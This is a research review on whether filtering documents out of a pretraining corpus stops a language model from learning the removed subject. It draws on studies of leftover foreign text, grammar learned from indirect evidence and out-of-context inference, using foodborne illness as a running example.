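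Passing mentions of a subject often vary in wording and context without anyone planning it. Travel diaries that mention salmonella describe different bad meals, but they mostly share the detail that someone fell ill, so a model lowers its loss across all of them by linking salmonella to illness. Identical menu warnings lack this variety, and a model might learn to complete the warning without being able to answer a question about eggs.

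Varied text about other subjects can also help. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people to the training data, and kept just one for each of the original people. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. By analogy, documents about other illnesses that stay in a filtered corpus could help a model use the few facts about salmonella that remain. However, the benefit depended on the added text having a similar form, and general prose did not produce it. A remark about salmonella in a page about lettuce may be too unlike a medical article for those documents to help much.

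These models had at most a few hundred million parameters and trained almost entirely on biographies, so the percentages won't carry over to a large model trained on the web. But the results show that a count of exposures can overstate what a model can use if most of the exposures repeat the same words.

### Larger models need fewer exposures

A larger model learns more from the same mention. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. Its gains also lasted longer, with an estimated learnability threshold of about 87 billion tokens, compared with 22 billion for the smaller model. The smaller model normally trains with larger steps, which could explain part of the difference in forgetting.

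In Gu and colleagues' experiments, each biography was about 100 tokens long, so the smaller of their two models started to learn when a given biography came up about once every 107 million tokens. The larger model started to learn at one exposure every 320 to 430 million tokens.

Suppose that one web page in 200,000 mentions that cooked rice left out overnight can make people ill. At 1,200 tokens per page, this fact appears about once every 240 million tokens. On those figures, that is too rare for a model with 70 million parameters to learn it, but frequent enough for one with 410 million trained on the same filtered corpus. Even if a developer trains a small model on that corpus and finds no knowledge of the subject, a large model might still learn about it. Gu and colleagues give a similar warning about using small models to choose training data for large ones.

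They found the same tendency in models people actually use. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects. The researchers measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which are only a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text and don't show whether it appears in dedicated documents or in mentions.

Making a model larger doesn't make every rare fact learnable, though. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that one would need about 10¹⁸ parameters to do as well as people on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. That is more than five million times as many parameters as the largest BLOOM model they tested. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, and training methods have changed since 2022. Still, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah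 and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on rarely stated knowledge as persistent, even though larger models have improved on average.

Collecting more text may not solve this problem. If the share of pages that mention a fact stays the same, the mentions are just as far apart in a larger corpus. New sources may not change that share much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora from different collections and found that the trivia facts common in one were nearly always common in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

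### What scattered mentions can teach

The second premise is weakest for short associations that people often repeat in different settings. "Raw chicken can make you ill" fits in a clause, so a single mention can convey all of it. People say it in recipes, travel diaries and complaints about restaurants, and this frequency and variety help a model learn it. The same is true of common symptoms, what a well-known product is for, and who is married to whom. A large model could probably learn most such facts about a common subject even if a developer removed every document dedicated to that subject.

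A model is less likely to learn rare details from the mentions that remain after filtering. Suppose that a few specialist pages give the temperature at which a certain toxin breaks down, and that after filtering only one document in 100 million still mentions it. The mentions would be 120 billion tokens apart, which is longer than the interval over which Chang and colleagues expect their larger model to retain anything. The model would also see many other temperatures in text about cooking, and might give one of those instead.

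Long procedures are probably even harder to learn from mentions. A passing remark seldom includes more than a step or two, or indicates which step comes next. Even if a model had an 80% chance of knowing each step of a 12-step procedure, and the chances were independent, it would know the whole procedure only about 7% of the time. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, each exposure helped least with the test sentences that combined several facts, although those facts had appeared together in one passage. When facts appear only in passing mentions, they are scattered over thousands of documents.

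Gu and colleagues found that models could learn to calculate the slope of a line from two points, a very short procedure, once examples were frequent enough. But they had taken every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics collection and replaced it with clear worked examples. A passing mention of a road's steep slope would not show a model how to do the calculation.

Explanations fall somewhere in between. Each step in explaining why old rice makes people ill is short enough to fit in a passing mention, but few people have reason to bring up bacterial spores outside documents about food poisoning.

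## Languages learned from corpora meant to exclude them

Several developers have filtered foreign-language pages out of a training corpus, and their models still learned some of those languages. These are the clearest natural cases of a model learning from what a filter left behind. Here the excluded language is the target subject, a page written in it is a dedicated document, and a foreign phrase quoted on an English page is an incidental mention.

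### GPT-2's French

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its training corpus, WebText, contained about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Radford, Wu and colleagues write in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they deliberately removed pages that weren't in English. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called GPT-2's translation ability rudimentary.

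OpenAI tested GPT-2's translation by giving it several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a new English sentence with nothing after the equals sign. They scored the model's continuation with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than swapping each word for its equivalent in an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, where its strong English helped. That beat several earlier systems that had learned without example translations, but the best such system scored 33.5.

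Even these low scores surprised the researchers, so they ran a language detector over WebText. It found 10 megabytes of French, or one 4,000th of the corpus. Earlier translation systems of this kind had typically learned from about 500 times as much French. Still, at roughly six bytes per word, 10 megabytes is about 1.6 million words, more than most people read in a year of studying a language.

All the examples Radford and colleagues print are French phrases on English pages. In one, a man says that "perfume" sounds better in French, as "parfum". In another, a writer quotes a politician's French post about lying and then translates it. Most examples give the English meaning beside the French, which makes them far more informative than the French phrases alone.

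Rathi and Radford base their claim that models can learn from short runs of tokens partly on this case. (Alec Radford is an author of both papers.) But some of the French in WebText may have been whole pages. The average WebText document was about 5 kilobytes, so 2,000 French pages that the filter missed would account for all 10 megabytes. The researchers don't report how much of the French came from missed pages and how much from quotations.

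### How much foreign text gets through

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, measured the foreign text in six English corpora. They ran a language classifier on every line and counted a line as foreign if the classifier was more than 60% confident. For C4, the largest corpus, they classified only the first 14% and extrapolated to the rest.

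Non-English text made up about 1.5% of a collection of news articles and less than 1% of each of the other corpora. The total still ranged from about 300,000 tokens in a collection of books to an estimated 406 million in C4, even though C4's developers had used a classifier to remove text that wasn't English. OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's corpus, had 18.6 million non-English tokens, including 2.5 million in French. The French text comes to roughly 15 megabytes, close to what OpenAI found in the original.

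Blevins and Zettlemoyer then sorted 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus by hand. The 200 from OpenWebText broke down as follows:

| Kind of line | Number |
|---|---|
| Entirely in a foreign language | 175 |
| English mixed with a foreign language | 4 |
| A passage and its translation | 2 |
| English with a foreign name or title | 1 |
| Entirely in English (classifier error) | 12 |
| No language at all, such as rows of symbols | 6 |

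Blevins and Zettlemoyer's examples of mixed text include a line from English Wikipedia that quotes the German description of a coat of arms. Many of the classifier's errors were lines of English dialect, such as "Dere's buzzards circlin' ova dem trees," which it flagged as foreign. In a corpus of stories, more than a quarter of the sampled lines flagged as foreign were in English.

The 175 lines suggest that much of the French in GPT-2's corpus came in whole paragraphs or pages. But the researchers counted lines rather than documents, so a line entirely in French could come from a French page that the filter missed or from a long quotation on an English page. The method also undercounts brief mentions, because a classifier that labels each line as a whole will usually label a line with 40 English words and three French ones as English. The true proportion of mentions is therefore probably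 higher than in the table, by an unknown amount.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested whether models learned from this text by evaluating three families of English models on more than 50 languages. In one test, they trained a simple classifier to identify each word's part of speech from the model's internal numbers. For the larger version of RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, accuracy in a language had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the amount of that language in the training data. Accuracy correlated more weakly with similarity to English, at about 0.3.

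RoBERTa had trained on about 1.5 million tokens of Croatian, and its larger version labelled 95% of Croatian words correctly. It had trained on only 7,000 tokens of Basque and got 72% right, below the 78% from giving each word its most common label. The correlations between the amount of training text in a language and accuracy in that language were much weaker for the other two model families, BERT and T5, perhaps because both replace many characters from non-Latin alphabets with a single "unknown" token.

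A correlation can't show that the leftover text taught the models these languages. For example, widely used languages also tend to have more borrowed words and place names in English text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer say the obvious next step is to retrain the models on text that is verifiably all English, but doubt that anyone can produce such a corpus at scale.

### Accidental translations in PaLM

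Google deliberately trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on many languages, but did not set out to include translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) asked whether PaLM's ability to translate came from translations that were in the corpus by accident. They call accidental exposure to two languages in one training passage "incidental bilingualism".

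The researchers labelled each token by language and picked out passages with a long enough run of English and of another language. These made up 1.4% of the training passages. They then converted every sentence in those passages into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, whatever its language. If an English sentence and a sentence in the other language from the same passage had similar enough numbers, they counted the two as a translation pair. They found more than 30 million pairs, covering all 44 languages they looked at, but only 0.34% of the training passages contained one.

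The pairs were of good quality. An ordinary translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. But most of the bilingual text wasn't translation. Briakou and colleagues read 100 of the English-French passages and found that 20 contained translations and another 20 contained text related in meaning but not directly translated. In 55, the French and English were unrelated in meaning. Some of those passages contained French names or book titles, some contained conversations in which people switched languages, and some came from web pages where separate French and English text appeared side by side.

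The researchers then trained small versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on four versions of the corpus. They first removed the passages with translations, then all other bilingual passages, and finally everything that wasn't English, each time replacing what they removed with other text. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

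| Model | Full corpus | No translations | No bilingual passages | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 |

Passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the training text, but removing them lowered the smaller model's score by 59%. The larger model's score fell by under 8%, so testing only the smaller model would again have been misleading.

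The English-only column is the closest to GPT-2's situation. Even after the researchers had removed all the foreign text their tools could find, the larger model scored 17.3, though only for languages in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues think larger models may make better use of the little foreign text that the filter missed, or of similarities between English and languages with the same script. The experiment can't show whether the model learned French from the remaining French text or worked out some French from English.

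Writing in a foreign language depended much more on foreign text than reading it did. With five examples in the prompt, the larger model's score for translating from English into the same four languages fell from 47.7 to 25.8 on a scale based on matching letters rather than words. GPT-2 was also much worse at translating into French than from it. A filter might similarly leave a model able to recognise the right answer about a subject but unable to write it.

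Test results also depend on how the prompt is worded. PaLM's translations out of English improved by 14 points on the letter-based scale when the prompt used each language's own name for itself, such as "Français" instead of "French". Most of the gain came from PaLM replying in the right language more often. The researchers found the better wording by looking at how translations appeared in the training text. A developer who asks about a filtered subject in only one way could likewise underestimate what the model has learned.

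### Removing mixed documents

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of this experiment in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). For each pair of languages, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on a corpus without the roughly 2% of documents that mixed the two. Removing those documents lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Scores on questions that required reading in one language and answering in another fell by about 10%, and scores on reasoning tests hardly changed.

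They then put back one kind of mixed document at a time. Parallel documents, which give the same content in both languages, made up 14% of the mixed documents, or about 0.3% of the whole corpus. They included dictionaries, theses with two abstracts and translated Airbnb listings. Restoring them alone brought the average score back to 20.2. Documents that switched between languages without translating made up 72% of the mixed documents, and restoring those brought it only to 12.4. (The scores for the six separate directions average slightly higher than these figures, at about 10 without mixed documents, 21 with the parallel ones and 14 with the switching ones, but the pattern is the same.)

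The documents that switched languages included English articles that quoted a foreign language in passing, much like the French phrases in WebText. These documents were about five times as common as the parallel ones but helped translation far less. How much a document helped depended on how explicitly it matched the two languages.

Without the mixed documents, the models tended to keep the gist of a sentence but lose its details. "The students should receive a grant immediately" became German for "The students should receive support", and a hero to "his kids and his wife" became a hero to "his family and his wife". However, Shao and colleagues removed only the documents that mixed two languages, so all these models still had billions of tokens of ordinary French, German or Spanish to learn from.

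In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model as it trained on nine languages without any deliberate translations. In an appendix, they estimate the share of sentences that had an accidental translation elsewhere in the text from the same stretch of training. It ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish. The matches were often between separate documents, so they aren't comparable to the pairs in PaLM's corpus. The researchers didn't train a model without these sentences, so they didn't measure what the parallel text contributed.

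In a second appendix, Körner and colleagues tried to use three counts to predict when the model would first translate a word correctly: how often the word had appeared in training, how often its translation had appeared, and how often the two had appeared close together. The three counts explained only 8.7% of the variation. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on trivia questions rose steadily with the number of documents containing both halves of a fact. They tested whether a finished model could recall a fact, while Körner and colleagues looked at when a model first got a word right. Still, the difference in results suggests that a model can learn many translations from general patterns of word use, without many examples of each pair.

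### Why a language is easier to learn from scraps

A language repeats its structure in nearly every sentence. Suppose a filter leaves 100,000 French sentences, about as many as 1.6 million words would make. The number of exposures to any one feature of French is then

exposures left = sentences left × share of sentences that show the feature

If a filter leaves 100,000 French sentences in a corpus and half of them show that adjectives usually follow nouns, the model has 50,000 examples of that rule. If one sentence in 50,000 mentions the year a certain bridge opened, the date appears only twice, and the model will probably forget it in between. The filter would therefore hide the date but not the grammar.

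It also matters little which French sentences survive filtering. A reader can learn how French forms plurals from either a food blog or a legal notice, but can learn the date of the bridge only from one of the few pages that give it.

Languages contain fact-like items too. A model can't infer from French grammar that "pamplemousse" means grapefruit, so it needs training text that uses the word in a helpful context. A model could easily learn common words and word order from leftover text and still not know most of the vocabulary. GPT-2's score of 5 BLEU is consistent with this, since it had learned a little French but not enough to be useful as a translator.

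Knowing English probably also helped the model with French. The two languages share an alphabet and thousands of similar words, so a model that has read only English can guess what "restaurant" or "information" means in a French sentence. In Körner and colleagues' experiment, the model translated about 90% of words correctly when it could copy the spelling, compared with 32% overall. If a filter removes medicine but keeps biology, the biology texts help in a similar way, because many medical terms and processes also come up in them.

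GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly, although it could learn from its whole corpus. Radford and colleagues had removed Wikipedia from that corpus to avoid overlap with their tests. The model still named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, so removing the best-known document dedicated to a fact didn't stop the model from learning it. But percentages of correct answers and BLEU scores can't be compared directly, and none of these studies compares how well a model learns a language and a body of facts from equal amounts of text left after filtering.

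A target subject resembles a language if most passages that touch on it display the same few patterns, and if knowing those patterns is useful without the details. Most subjects have some of each kind of content:

| Target subject | What most passages repeat | What few passages state |
|---|---|---|
| French | Word order and common words | The meanings of rare words |
| A programming language | Syntax and common commands | How an obscure library handles errors |
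| Human behaviour | People act on what they want and believe | The results of a particular psychology experiment |
| Foodborne illness | Bad food makes people ill | The temperature that destroys a certain toxin |
| A nerve agent | It is extremely poisonous | The steps for making it |

Programming languages are probably the closest match to natural languages. Almost any Python snippet in a forum post follows the same rules about indentation and brackets, so a developer who deleted every tutorial would still leave thousands of examples of correct syntax. Manners and writing style are similar, since nearly every conversation shows how people greet each other or disagree. Human behaviour is also similar, though a story shows what someone did more often than it explains why.

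The dangerous information about a nerve agent belongs in the right-hand column, and GPT-2's French gives little reason to expect a model to learn it from passing mentions.

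## Learning what the remaining text never states

GPT-2 learned its French from French that remained in its corpus. The last premise behind document filtering is that a model can't infer information that the remaining text never states. To test this directly, researchers have to remove every statement of some piece of information from a corpus. That is nearly impossible for a subject like food poisoning, which people can mention in countless ways, but much easier for a rule of grammar. A program that labels parts of speech can find almost every sentence that uses a given construction, so researchers can delete those sentences and see whether a model learns the construction from the others.

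### Rules of grammar without examples

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) explains that linguists distinguish direct from indirect positive evidence that a construction is acceptable. Direct evidence consists of sentences that use the construction, while indirect evidence consists of other kinds of sentences from which a learner can infer that it is acceptable. Indirect evidence is therefore a form of implicit evidence in which the target subject is a rule of grammar.

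Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) named the method filtered corpus training. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they wrote a filter for a construction, deleted the matching sentences from a corpus of English Wikipedia text, trained a model from scratch on the rest and tested it on the deleted construction. The test questions came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is grammatical, but it isn't if "herself" replaces "themselves". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

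Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who use the same filters in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, report that removing the direct examples generally had only a modest effect on these scores. Patil and colleagues had chosen filters that erred toward removing too much, so relatively few examples should have slipped through. But some of the filters were deliberately narrow. Those for plurals and passives, for instance, removed the construction only where it occurred with the words in the BLiMP questions. The training text still contained thousands of other passives, so those tests show that the model can extend a rule to new words, but not that it can learn the rule without examples.

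### Learning "a beautiful five days"

A rare phrase is a stricter test. English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 sentences with this pattern in a 100-million-word corpus, or about one sentence in 4,700. They trained some models on the full corpus and others on a version that replaced those sentences with the same amount of other text.

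The researchers then tested the models on about 2,000 new phrases of the same kind. Each phrase had four faulty versions, one with the adjective and number swapped and three with a word missing. To get a phrase right, a model had to rate it above all four, which would happen 6.25% of the time by chance. The models trained on the full corpus got 70% right, and those trained without any examples of such phrases still got 47%. Models that only count short runs of words got none right, so common word sequences don't explain the result.

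The search could have missed a few examples, just as a filter misses some documents. Misra and Mahowald estimated that it had missed fewer than 300. To test how much models could learn from that many, they replaced 300 of the sentences with a scrambled pattern, such as "a five beautiful days", and checked whether models learned it. The results hardly changed, so missed examples probably don't explain the 47%.

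In another version, they replaced all the examples with versions in the order "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus scored about 37% on the scrambled pattern, which appeared more than 2,000 times, and about 43% on the correct one, which never appeared. The models evidently learned more about the correct pattern from the rest of the corpus than they learned from direct examples about a pattern that doesn't fit English.

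To find out where this knowledge came from, Misra and Mahowald removed several related constructions as well, one at a time:

| Also removed | Example | Number of cases | Effect on the unseen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern after "the" and similar words | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and the like before a plural | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Much less probable |
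| Plural measures treated as a single thing | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Much less probable |
| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" | "a beautiful day" | 571,874 | Much less probable |
| Random sentences, for comparison | Any | 571,874 | Little |

The most similar construction mattered least. Each useful sentence supplied part of the pattern. "A few plums" shows that "a" can come before a plural, and "6 months is a long time" shows that several months can count as one thing. When a model trains on "a few plums", it adjusts parameters that it also uses for other plurals after "a", so the update can also make "a beautiful five days" more probable. The model can then combine the parts into a phrase that was not in its training text.

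The models trained without examples also matched some of people's finer preferences, rating phrases such as "a blue five pencils" below phrases with adjectives such as "hefty" or "beautiful". But the tests only measured which wording a model assigned a higher probability. Misra and Mahowald did not test whether the models understood what the phrases meant, and a model could rank sentences correctly without being able to explain the rule.

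### Corpora the size of a child's experience

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, associated with Noam Chomsky and debated by linguists since the 1960s, holds that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar because they reliably learn rules that the speech around them rarely or never demonstrates. A developer who expects a filtered model to stay ignorant similarly assumes that the text contains too little to teach the missing material, but concludes that the model won't learn it.

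In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained from scratch learn four of the classic rules. Their corpora contained 10, 30 or 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five, and came mostly from transcribed speech and film subtitles. They removed the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules. Before the removal, about 0.2% of sentences demonstrated the rule for yes/no questions and 0.07% the rule for reflexive pronouns. For comparison, they trained other models on corpora of the same size with these sentences put back at their natural rate.

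The table gives the average accuracy of transformer models, the type used in nearly all current language models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Rule | Acceptable sentence | 10 million words, no examples | 50 million words, no examples | 50 million words, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | "Will the man who did read the book leave?" | 55.7% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy said the girl likes herself" | 52.8% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
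| Limits on questions with "what" and "who" | "What did the girl see that he likes?" | 68.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | "When do you wanna laugh?" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 75.2% |

The researchers put examples back for only two rules, yes/no questions and reflexive pronouns, and the examples made little difference for either. The models had learned something about reflexives without examples. They had barely learned the rule for yes/no questions with or without examples, so that row isn't evidence for or against premise three. Even models trained on 100 million words stayed near chance on the hardest yes/no questions.

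Models learned the "wanna" rule somewhat better from the filtered corpus, perhaps because the filter had deleted so many ordinary questions that questions with "wanna" made up a larger share of what remained. A document filter could likewise make some surviving mentions of a subject more prominent, although the effect would be small if the filter removed only a small part of the corpus.

What a model can infer also depends on the model. Older recurrent networks scored consistently above chance on all four rules only when trained on at least 50 million words, and models that count runs of five words never did. GPT-5.4, trained on far more text, scored above 90% on every subtype of the four rules. Its training text presumably included direct examples, so its scores don't show whether it inferred the rules, but a large model can clearly learn a rule that small models fail to learn.

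### The sentences that did the teaching

In the experiments so far, researchers could test only indirect evidence they had thought of in advance. Dai and colleagues searched for such evidence without a prior hypothesis. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a model's answers, to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena. After setting aside the direct examples, they retrained the models without the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

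For every phenomenon and all five models, accuracy fell more than it did when 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary were removed. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Direct examples made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for a phenomenon, and never more than about a third.

For five phenomena, the corpus contained enough direct examples to compare removing equal numbers of direct and indirect sentences. Removing 60,000 of the direct examples lowered accuracy less than removing the 60,000 indirect sentences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random, and some direct examples remained. Still, a developer who deleted direct examples because they assumed these models learned mostly from them would have been wrong.

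The influential sentences look ordinary. One BLiMP question is whether "Raymond is selling this" should end in "sketch" or "sketches". An influential sentence for that phenomenon was "It is not positioned to compete with those products". It shares no main words with the question but shows that "those" goes with a plural. Influential sentences were only slightly more similar in vocabulary to the test questions than random sentences were, but much more likely to share some of the grammatical structure the filter targeted. Accuracy fell less when Dai and colleagues instead removed 60,000 sentences chosen for similar vocabulary.

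This is a problem for filtering by subject, because a keyword list or topic classifier mostly responds to words. It would be unlikely to select a sentence about competing products when the target is the grammar of "this sketch". If models learned facts about the world in the same way, some of their knowledge of salmonella would come from text that does not look like text about illness.

But these results come from models with 67 million parameters, and the drops were largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned, where a small change in the corpus could easily alter an answer. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many of their indirect sentences were direct examples that the filters had missed. They cite several studies that found less learning from indirect evidence, including one by Oba and colleagues that found only weak generalisation.

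### Inferring facts from scattered clues

A fact about the world may leave fewer traces in text than a rule of grammar, which affects almost every sentence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model can infer such a fact from clues in separate training documents. They had filtering in mind, because a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave hints about it in, say, descriptions of standard laboratory procedures.

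Drawing a conclusion from facts in separate training documents, none of which is in the prompt, is called out-of-context inference. In *Connecting the Dots*, the hidden fact is a latent value z. One process turns z into training documents, and another turns it into test questions of a different kind:

training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

test questions Q ~ φ_E(z)

The model trains on the documents and then answers the questions without access to them. No document states z, but the model must work it out from the documents together to do well on the questions. Treutlein and colleagues also didn't let the model write out its reasoning before answering.

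In their best-known task, z was the identity of a city. They chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". The training documents gave distances and compass directions between the labelled cities and known cities. One might state that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance normally settles which point is correct. The researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures, and used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the labelled one.

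They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an already pretrained OpenAI model, on 25,225 such examples, or 5,045 for each city. They did this ten times, varying the labels, wording and order. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. The models also answered questions that the distances don't settle directly. For example, they gave an average probability of 57% to the correct local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. This required a model to identify the country and use what it knew about French or Japanese cooking.

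The other four tasks used coins, functions and hidden numbers:

| Task | What the training examples showed | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but a detectable difference between biases of 70% and 80% |
| Functions | One input and output at a time, under a meaningless name | The formula, such as x + 14 | Right for most simple formulas, poor for more complex ones |
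| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from either of two functions, with no names | Which two functions produced them | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each hidden number | Average probability of 80% for the correct value |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. A person would need at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% confidence, so no single example could reveal the bias. The models did not often state the correct bias, but those trained on the 80% coin usually gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers used these probabilities to correctly identify the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

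A correct answer could also be a lucky guess. A model asked for a simple function might answer x + 14 whatever it was trained on. For most questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often a model gave the same answer when they asked about the wrong label. The functions task had 19 functions, so a model that ignored the label but always named one of them would give any particular answer about 5% of the time. A score well above that means the model has linked the right function to the right name.

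The researchers also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. This model did worse than the fine-tuned ones on all five tasks, and essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden numbers. The fine-tuned models therefore probably inferred the hidden value during training, rather than remembering the examples and working out the answer when asked.

Models trained on separate functions were only 6% better than the baseline at applying one function to the output of another, even though the researchers had trained them on examples of the same task with other functions. Models did worst when the clues had no shared name, as in the mixture task. The results also varied a good deal between training runs and with the wording of questions. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that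 would matter for safety.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models, although the two may differ in design as well as size. Both are now far behind the best models, so their failures are a poor guide to what a current model can infer.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Imran, Lamb and Atkinson trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, then showed it sample answers. It could identify at least one of the chatbots that would give them. This is abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to answer questions without writing out the steps. Each question, such as who taught the friend of someone's sister, required chaining two to four facts. The models could learn to do this, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts. A model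 may therefore need far more evidence to make a long inference than a short one when it doesn't write out the steps.

### From Paris to a filtered subject

*Connecting the Dots* does not show that a filtered model would learn what the filter removed. GPT-3.5 had been trained on thousands of documents about Paris before it was trained on text about City 50337, so it only had to infer that the new label referred to Paris. A filter is meant to prevent the model from learning about the subject in the first place.

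In the formal set-up, if two possible values of z would produce the same documents, a model can't learn which is right, however much it trains on those documents. The distances to City 50337 would be the same whatever people there ate, so the model can't have learned anything about French food from them. It used the distances to identify the place, and it already knew about the food from earlier training.

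Suppose instead that a developer had removed every trace of Paris before pretraining. A model could still work out from the distances that a city lay at a certain point in northern France, because the distances depend on the location. It could perhaps infer that people there speak French and use euros, if it had learned that about the rest of the country. It could not infer that the city was called Paris or that it had an iron tower 330 metres tall.

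The same division applies to foodborne illness. A corpus with no documents about it and no mentions of it could still contain ordinary cooking instructions given without reasons. Recipes might include scrubbing the board after cutting raw chicken, refrigerator manuals might recommend keeping raw meat on the bottom shelf, and restaurant guides might require separate knives. Together, these instructions imply that raw meat carries something unwanted that spreads by contact and dripping. If the recipes also require cooking chicken all the way through, a model might infer that heat gets rid of it.

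However, the recipes would be much the same if the bacterium had another name, or if people fell ill after three days instead of one. A model can't learn those details from the recipes, so it could only guess them or learn them from text the filter missed.

The clues about City 50337 were also unusually easy to learn from. They all gave the same kind of information about the same label, and one training example in five concerned that city. Web text is much less uniform. If 5,045 clues were spread evenly through the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used for *Deep Ignorance*, they would appear in about one document in 81,000, or roughly once every 24 updates. That may still be often enough, since models can retain simple statements that appear far less often. But a clue is harder to use than a statement. Training on a recipe that recommends separate knives lowers the model's loss on the next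 recipe whether or not the model has inferred why cooks use them, so training does less to make it infer the common cause.

Treutlein and colleagues note that ordinary pretraining text contains many irrelevant documents, which could hide the pattern, but is also more varied than their fine-tuning examples, which could help a model notice it.

A shared label probably helps considerably. "City 50337" appeared in every clue about that city, so the model could connect what it learned from them. Passing mentions left in by a document filter can provide such a label. The hydroponics page gives the model the name "salmonella", and a page on chicken that uses the name links it to the rules about knives and chopping boards. A few mentions may therefore make implicit evidence more useful, and the two together could have more effect than the sum of each alone. None of these experiments tests that combination.

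### What related concepts can supply

The experiments on grammar help answer the objection about Paris. Misra and Mahowald's models hadn't already learned the phrase "a beautiful five days", but they could assemble much of it from "a few plums" and other remaining constructions. By analogy, a model might not need an existing concept of foodborne illness if it has the parts. It would learn from documents about wound infections that invisible organisms can make people ill, and from documents about preserving food that some organisms grow on meat. Together with the advice on raw chicken, these facts come close to the missing idea.

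How well a model can infer the removed facts depends on what else the filter removed. A filter for foodborne illness alone leaves the rest of medicine in place, while a filter for all of medicine removes more of the related facts the model would infer from. Developers usually want to remove as little as possible, but a narrow filter leaves the most material for inference.

The analogy with grammar is weaker in other respects. Rules of grammar overlap heavily, which is why Dai and colleagues found that related grammatical phenomena shared about twice as many influential sentences as unrelated ones did. A model also practices combining grammatical patterns in every sentence it reads, but it seldom has to combine a fact about wounds with a fact about chicken to predict the next word. And in a grammar test, the model only has to choose the better of two sentences, which is much easier than describing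 an illness that nobody has mentioned.

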